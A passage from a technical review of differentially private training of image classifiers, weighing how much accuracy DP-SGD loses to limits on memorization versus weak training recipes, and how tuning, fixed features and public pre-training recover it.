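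Researchers split CelebA into small subpopulations in two ways, each using a different set of 11 attributes, such as hair colour and facial hair. The two splits had similar distributions of subpopulation sizes, but private training greatly reduced accuracy on the small subpopulations in only one of them, so size alone does not predict which groups lose accuracy.

### When the effect on groups is small

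Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove that private training cannot change group gaps by much if there is enough data and the model is simple. Their argument has two steps:

1. With d parameters and n training examples, the private model ends up within a distance proportional to √d/(nε) of the best ordinary one.
2. A small change in the parameters can flip a prediction only if the model was nearly undecided about it. A group that the model classifies with a wide margin therefore keeps almost the same accuracy.

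The bound also limits how much privacy can make an unfair model fairer. Mangold and colleagues computed it for logistic regression at ε = 1, with noise added to the parameters after training. On CelebA, with 182,339 training examples, privacy changes the average gap between each sex's accuracy and overall accuracy by at most 9.8 points. On US census data with about 1.5 million examples, the limit is 0.26 points.

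These guarantees do not extend to neural networks. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, but two training runs of a deep network can end with very different weights. The rate would also be much less favourable, because √d/n for a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images is about 1,800 times as large as in the CelebA example.

### Which gaps survive careful tuning?

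The earliest studies may have exaggerated the accuracy gaps between groups by training private networks with settings that suited ordinary ones. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that private networks need not widen these gaps if researchers tune them separately. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), using four tabular datasets, CelebA and a version of MNIST with few 8s, mostly at ε = 5. They tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length, activation function, optimizer and clipping threshold, and checked whether the differences were statistically significant.

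Tuning the private networks directly often balanced accuracy and fairness better than reusing settings from non-private training, but it did not reliably remove the accuracy gaps between groups. Esipova and colleagues' global scaling was also sensitive to its settings, as expected, since it is equivalent to adapting the clipping threshold.

De Oliveira and colleagues measured AUC, whereas most earlier work measured accuracy, and the two can give different results. On a census dataset for predicting income, Demelius and colleagues found that private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap. Only two of de Oliveira and colleagues' five datasets had a significantly larger AUC gap before tuning, so there was little disparity for tuning to reduce.

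Even the search by Demelius and colleagues did not cover the best private training settings. Their largest batch size was 512 and their highest clipping threshold was 1, while the strongest image results use batches of thousands. The accuracy gaps that remained after their search may therefore not be the smallest possible.

The accuracy gap for a rare class depends on the training recipe. Private networks trained with roughly 500 images of one digit have scored 26% and 66% on that digit in Esipova and colleagues' runs, 77% in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, and 93% in Xu and Chen's, which had the smallest ε. The comparison is loose because Xu and Chen reduced the number of 5s instead of 8s and kept only 3,000 images of each other digit. But the 67-point spread is far too wide for the privacy guarantee to explain.

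Which group loses more also depends on the measure. In Esipova and colleagues' CelebA runs, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 15.7 points for people with glasses and 9.3 points for people without them, but it multiplied the error rate by 2.5 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. As with the image benchmarks, a higher starting error rate makes the loss in points look larger, which may explain part of the pattern that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call "the poor become poorer". Their digit experiment shows unequal harm more clearly, because errors rose almost eightfold on 8s but only doubled on 2s.

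No tuning, however, can lift the Gaussian limit on subpopulations with only one or two training examples, which is strict at ε = 1.

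## How much of the lost accuracy comes from lost memorization?

At ε = 8, lost memorization probably explains only a few of the 14 points of accuracy that private training loses on CIFAR-10, and roughly a third or less of the 37 points it loses on ImageNet. Private networks also misclassify many ordinary training images that no network needs to memorize. Better training methods have recovered tens of points without weakening the privacy guarantee.

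### The sizes side by side

When Feldman and Zhang removed memorized or influential images from ordinary training, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 points on ImageNet. Private training from scratch loses at least 22 points on CIFAR-100 and about 37 on ImageNet.

Removing images probably understates how much accuracy is lost by limiting the influence of every example at once, because the network can still memorize any image that remains. Removal also misses subpopulations with a few training examples. If a subpopulation has two, neither gets a high memorization score, because a network trained without one can learn from the other. The removal experiment therefore keeps both, but at ε = 1 a private network that would otherwise guess among ten classes can label such images correctly at most 23% of the time.

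Feldman's theorem gives a rough estimate of how much test accuracy a network would lose if it could memorize nothing. An ordinary network's average memorization score is at most 100% minus its test accuracy, and a network that could memorize nothing would get a share of its training images wrong that is about equal to that average score. In Feldman's main numerical case, each singleton that the network gets wrong lowers test accuracy by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. The total loss is then about 0.47 times the average score.

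| Collection | Private gap at ε = 8 | Average memorization score, ordinary network | Estimated loss with no memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 14 points | at most 5 points | at most 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | at least 22 points | at most 24 points | at most 11 points |
| ImageNet | about 37 points | at most 24 points | at most 11 points |

These estimates treat every memorized image as a singleton and assume that real subpopulations have frequencies like those in Feldman's example. If failing to memorize each image lowered accuracy by a full 1/n, the estimated losses would double. That could account for the whole known gap on CIFAR-100, but it would leave 9 points unexplained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

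Feldman and Zhang estimated that 888 CIFAR-100 test images depended strongly on a single training image. Ordinary networks classified 72% of these images correctly, so a private network that got them all wrong would lose 6.4 percentage points of accuracy. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a loss of less than 3 points. Most of the accuracy lost in private training must therefore come from test images that depend on many training images, or only weakly on any one.

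A fair comparison would need an ordinary network with the same limit on each example's influence but without noise or a restricted number of steps. Nobody has a clean way to train one, since penalties on memorization tend to move it to another part of the network. It would be more practical to train thousands of private networks on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did with ordinary networks, and measure how much of the lost accuracy falls on test images that depend on one or a few training images. This would still take a lot of computation. In timings by Bao and Bindschaedler, one epoch of a leading private recipe on CIFAR-10 took 94 times as long as an ordinary epoch.

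### Private networks misclassify their own training images

Training accuracy is the best evidence that lost memorization is not the only cause. With their full recipe at ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 79.7% on CIFAR-10 validation images and only 81.5% on the training images. An ordinary Wide ResNet labels more than 95% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, so at most about 5% of images are hard to label without having trained on them. The private network got 18.5% of its training images wrong, so at least 13 points of that error are on images that an ordinary network would usually get right without training on them.

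At ε = 8, the privacy guarantee hardly restricts what a network can learn from three similar images, let alone from the hundreds that share an ordinary pattern. The private network makes these errors because it fails to learn patterns that the guarantee would let it learn.

Mokhtari and colleagues saw the same difference. They had to stop ordinary training early to prevent overfitting, but private training did not overfit. In De and colleagues' experiments, changes that raised training accuracy under DP-SGD usually raised test accuracy too. They removed weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, because both lowered training and validation accuracy.

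### Features that nobody has to learn

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh compared private convolutional networks with private classifiers trained on hand-designed features from a ScatterNet, whose fixed filters respond to edges and textures at eight angles.

| Test accuracy | ε | Convolutional network, trained from pixels | Linear classifier on fixed features | Same linear classifier, no privacy |
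|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 86.1% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.2% | 67.0% | 71.1% |

A small convolutional network on the fixed features did even better on CIFAR-10, reaching 69.3% accuracy. Accuracy with the fixed features also depended much less on tuning. The worst settings that Tramèr and Boneh tried for the linear classifier gave 59.5%, slightly above the best result for the network trained from pixels. Without privacy, the network trained from pixels is more accurate, because learned features are better when training has no added noise.

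Having fewer parameters to train, and so less noise, doesn't seem to explain why fixed features help. On MNIST, the linear classifier had more parameters (40,000) than the convolutional network (26,000). On CIFAR-10, shrinking the convolutional network to about the size of the linear classifier made little difference.

Tramèr and Boneh found a better explanation, which is that private training ends before a network can finish learning its features from scratch. On CIFAR-10, they trained models on fixed features and a network on raw pixels, each with and without noise at two learning rates. All runs used clipping. Noise severely reduced accuracy at the high rate, which suited training without noise. At the low rate, which suited training with noise, the models learned at about the same speed with or without it. The models on fixed features learned quickly even at the low rate, while the network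 trained from pixels learned slowly. Private training needs small steps so that the noise averages out, and the privacy budget limits how many steps it can take.

This explanation does not involve rare examples. The fixed filters contain no information about unusual birds or trucks, yet using them recovered 8 to 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

More private data also closes the gap. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10 and found that the network trained from pixels needed about ten times as much data to overtake the fixed features. This fits both explanations because a larger dataset allows more steps and supplies more examples of each rare subpopulation.

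### What each change to the recipe added

De and colleagues started from a 40-layer Wide ResNet without batch normalization and added five techniques one at a time. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, tuned the learning rate and noise multiplier, and reported the median of five runs.

| Technique added | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Validation gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
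| None (batches of 256) | 51.2% | 50.8% | – |
| Group normalization | 67.9% | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardization | 74.7% | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 79.4% | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.3 |

Group normalization replaces the batch normalization that DP-SGD rules out. Without normalization, signals can grow or fade as they pass through 40 layers, which makes a deep network hard to train. The normalization has to go on the branch that computes each block's change to its input, not on the shortcut that carries the input forward unchanged.

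Larger batches reduce the noise in each averaged gradient when the number of epochs is fixed. In a separate test with a 16-layer network, accuracy rose with every increase in batch size from 256 to 16,384. With batches of 4,096, the best noise multiplier was about 3, which allowed about 2,500 steps. Extra steps almost always raise training accuracy in ordinary training, but here training for longer at the same ε lowered it because each step needed more noise.

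**Weight standardization** gives the weights feeding into each unit a standard mean and variance. De and colleagues found it most useful with large batches. Its gain of 1.2 points is about the size of the variation between runs, so this table is only weak evidence that it helps.

Ordinary training shows the network one randomly cropped or flipped copy of an image at a time. Under DP-SGD this lowered accuracy, probably because the random changes made the gradients more variable. De and colleagues average the gradients of 16 copies of each image and clip the result once. Each image still contributes at most the clipping limit C, so the extra copies take more computation but don't weaken privacy. Clipping each copy's gradient separately would weaken privacy, because one image could contribute many times to a step. Validation accuracy rose more than training accuracy, so the copies also helped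 the network generalize.

Parameter averaging cancels some of the noise by using a running average of the network's parameters over recent steps instead of the final parameters. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already covers the parameters at every step.

Each technique was added on top of the previous ones, so its individual gain depends on the order, but the total gain of 29 points does not. The privacy guarantee was the same in the first and last rows, so at least 29 points of the baseline's lost accuracy came from the training recipe and not from the limit on memorization.

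### Which improvements held up

Bao and Bindschaedler, whose replication study reproduced all eleven of the private training methods it tested, judged that seven reliably delivered their claimed gains in new settings:

- large batches combined with a high noise multiplier
- a different order of activation and normalization layers
- De and colleagues' averaging over altered copies
- a later method that also mixes altered copies together
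- Tramèr and Boneh's fixed features
- Tang and colleagues' initial training on synthetic images
- fine-tuning only a small part of a pre-trained network.

The conclusion about the mixing method is less independent than the others, because Bao also led the paper that proposed the method. The conclusion about partial fine-tuning seems too favorable, since on three new datasets partial fine-tuning did no better than training only the last layer.

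The four methods that fell short were an extra normalization layer, two clipping methods (including automatic clipping) and a scheme that fine-tunes only the first and last layers. Automatic clipping matched standard clipping almost exactly, at 98.14% against 98.15% on MNIST. Combining methods often added nothing. For example, the extra normalization layer raised accuracy by about one point on its own, but by almost none on top of De and colleagues' techniques.

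Some published accuracy gains are smaller than the variation between random seeds. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with 500 different random seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%.

The better recipes helped less under stronger privacy. The table shows the reproduced results for a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a small convolutional network on fixed features.

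| Test accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.2% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 71.7% |
| With averaging over altered copies | 32.4% | 49.0% | 56.1% | 77.8% |
| Fixed features | – | – | 60.9% | 72.4% |

Fixed features give higher accuracy than learned features at ε = 1, where there is little privacy budget for learning features, and lower accuracy at ε = 8, where the network can learn better ones. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's account of slow learning. It also means that the part of the accuracy gap that can be recovered at ε = 8 may be harder to recover at ε = 1.

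### What public pre-training recovers

Public pre-training removes most of the accuracy gap. De and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet without privacy, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. It reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 56.8% when trained from scratch, and 96.7% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.3% at ε = 1 and 81.8% at ε = 8. Training only the last layer gave 93.1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, so the features learned on ImageNet account for nearly all of the accuracy.

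At ε = 1, no CIFAR-10 image can have a memorization score above about 0.11. A network can therefore come close to ordinary accuracy on this dataset while memorizing almost nothing from it, provided it starts with good features.

Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* that pre-training helps far more in private training than in ordinary training. In one text-generation task, it raised the score for matching human-written text from 65.7 to 69.5 in ordinary training, and from 24.3 to 63.2 in private training at ε = 8. They suggest that the network first settles into one of many valleys, or "basins", of the loss surface, and then moves to the bottom of it. The gradients that point towards a good basin can be small, so noise easily sends the network into a worse one.

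To test this, Ganesh and colleagues added to private training on CIFAR-10 a fixed number of epochs with little or no noise that could go at the start or the end. Placing them all at the start worked best, whether they used public images similar to the private ones, dissimilar public images, or the private images with low noise. This is evidence against lost memorization as the main cause. Networks tend to fit unusual images after common patterns, so if the main problem were failing to fit unusual images, the extra epochs should have helped most at the end.

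The evidence on timing is mixed. Watson and colleagues found that networks which switched from ordinary to private training lost their early advantage. The learning rate may explain the inconsistency, since large noisy steps can push a network out of a good basin. In a speech-recognition experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, a network that began with public data and continued privately stayed in the same basin as one trained entirely on public data, while a network trained privately throughout ended in a different basin.

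### Does the public data already contain the rare examples?

Pre-training would be weaker evidence if the public images had supplied the rare examples that the private network could not memorize. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that popular benchmarks make this likely. ImageNet covers every class in CIFAR-10, and both consist of web photographs. CLIP, which was also trained on web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any CIFAR-10 training. In their view, private fine-tuning on such data mostly adapts a network to smaller pictures of objects it has already learned to recognize.

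The objection also applies to the long tail. A network trained without privacy on over a million web photographs was free to memorize rare birds and odd camera angles, many of which may also occur in CIFAR-10. In that case, memorization would still have happened, but on other people's data. Tramèr and colleagues add that this data has no privacy protection. The language model GPT-2 memorized one man's phone number from a public web page, and private fine-tuning would not remove it.

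Several results show that the tail cannot explain the whole benefit:

- Tang and colleagues' synthetic images contain no birds or trucks, rare or common, but initial training on them raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 by more than 15 points. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the result at 72.5% and got 70.8% with satellite photographs instead.
- Ganesh and colleagues cite an experiment that treated 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images as public. Pre-training on those 2,000 images raised accuracy at ε = 2 by 7.1 points, from 64.9%. So small a sample can include only a small part of the tail.
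- De and colleagues first pre-trained on a large image collection that still contained copies of ImageNet training images. After they removed the copies, several of their private ImageNet results improved. They think the filtering also removed low-quality images.

Medical images are a harder test of pre-training on web photographs because they look so different. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada and colleagues pre-trained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. Its AUC on CheXpert was 89.2% at ε = 8 and 90.0% without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, it was 79.5% and 81.1%. Ordinary photographs can hardly contain the rare cases in chest X-rays, so the small gap suggests that learning general features matters more than memorizing rare cases. Tramèr and colleagues note that the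 study has no private baseline trained from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues combined a ScatterNet with a convolutional network, used no public images, and reached 79.7% on CheXpert at ε = 8. This suggests that pre-training adds nine or ten points, although the two networks differ.

Pre-training helps more on some tasks than others. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large pre-trained model that scored 59.6% on a medical image dataset where guessing gives about 50%. The model had not trained on any of those images, so private fine-tuning might have improved its score.

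Xu and Chen (2026) varied the mismatch directly by rotating the private images. As the rotation increased, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 37%. Accuracy fell less on MNIST and with a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

| Test accuracy by rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |

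A small convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 58% at the same ε. Relative to that network, the benefit of pre-training shrinks from 12 points to 1 at a rotation of 22.5 degrees, and at larger angles pre-training lowers accuracy. The paper's theory predicts this pattern, because the loss at the start of fine-tuning grows with the angle and can exceed that of a network with random parameters.

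However, the comparison is unfair to pre-training, because fine-tuning used only part of the 10,000-image test set, while training from scratch used the usual 50,000 images. With so few private images, a network trained from scratch would probably have scored well below 58%. The comparison also lacks results for fine-tuning without privacy, which would lose accuracy on rotated images too. The experiment shows that pre-trained features transfer less well to unfamiliar images. It cannot show whether the tail in particular is what those features lack, because rotation changes common and rare images alike.

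### Dividing the gap

The Gaussian limit gives a rough estimate of the loss that no private method with DP-SGD's kind of guarantee can avoid. At ε = 8 with ten classes, a network that could otherwise only guess a singleton's label can learn to label it correctly up to 65% of the time, and so keep about three-fifths of the possible benefit of memorizing it. Memorization adds about 2.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the unavoidable loss there is about 1 point. With 1,000 classes the limit is 8%, so nearly all of the estimated 11 points that memorization adds on ImageNet are unavoidably lost. Both estimates assume that the network has no other information about the labels of rare images. Better features would provide some and reduce the loss.

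| Points of accuracy at ε = 8 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between ordinary training and DP-SGD from random parameters | about 14 | about 37 |
| Unavoidable loss on rare examples | about 1 | up to about 10 |
| Recovered by starting from synthetic images | about 4 | 0.2 |
| Not yet attributed | about 9 | about 27 |

This gap remains after large improvements. On ImageNet, accuracy without outside data rose from 6.9% to 39.2% within about a year, at a smaller ε. Researchers have also searched the settings for ImageNet far less thoroughly than those for CIFAR-10, because each run takes so much compute. Better training would therefore probably recover part of the unattributed loss.

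Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable for reasons unrelated to rare examples. Ganesh and colleagues use a known lower limit on the error of any private estimate of an average. For p numbers estimated from n examples, the extra loss is on the order of p/(ε²n²) + 1/n, compared with 1/n without privacy. With p = 1,000,000, n = 50,000 and ε = 1, the privacy term is 20 times as large as the 1/n term, even if every example is typical. They also construct a problem that private training cannot solve with private data alone but can solve easily after pre-training on a small public sample. Nobody knows how closely image classification resembles that problem.

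Public pre-training can't settle how much of the lost accuracy comes from lost memorization. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, it brought private accuracy on ImageNet to within 1.4 points of the same network trained without privacy. A private classifier can therefore be accurate when its features come from public data, but this doesn't establish whether DP-SGD could learn equally good features from 1.3 million private images.

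As privacy gets stronger, the unexplained part of the accuracy gap grows faster than the part due to rare examples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the gap is about 38 points. The unavoidable loss on rare examples rises to only about 2 points, and synthetic images recover about 15, which leaves about 20 unexplained.
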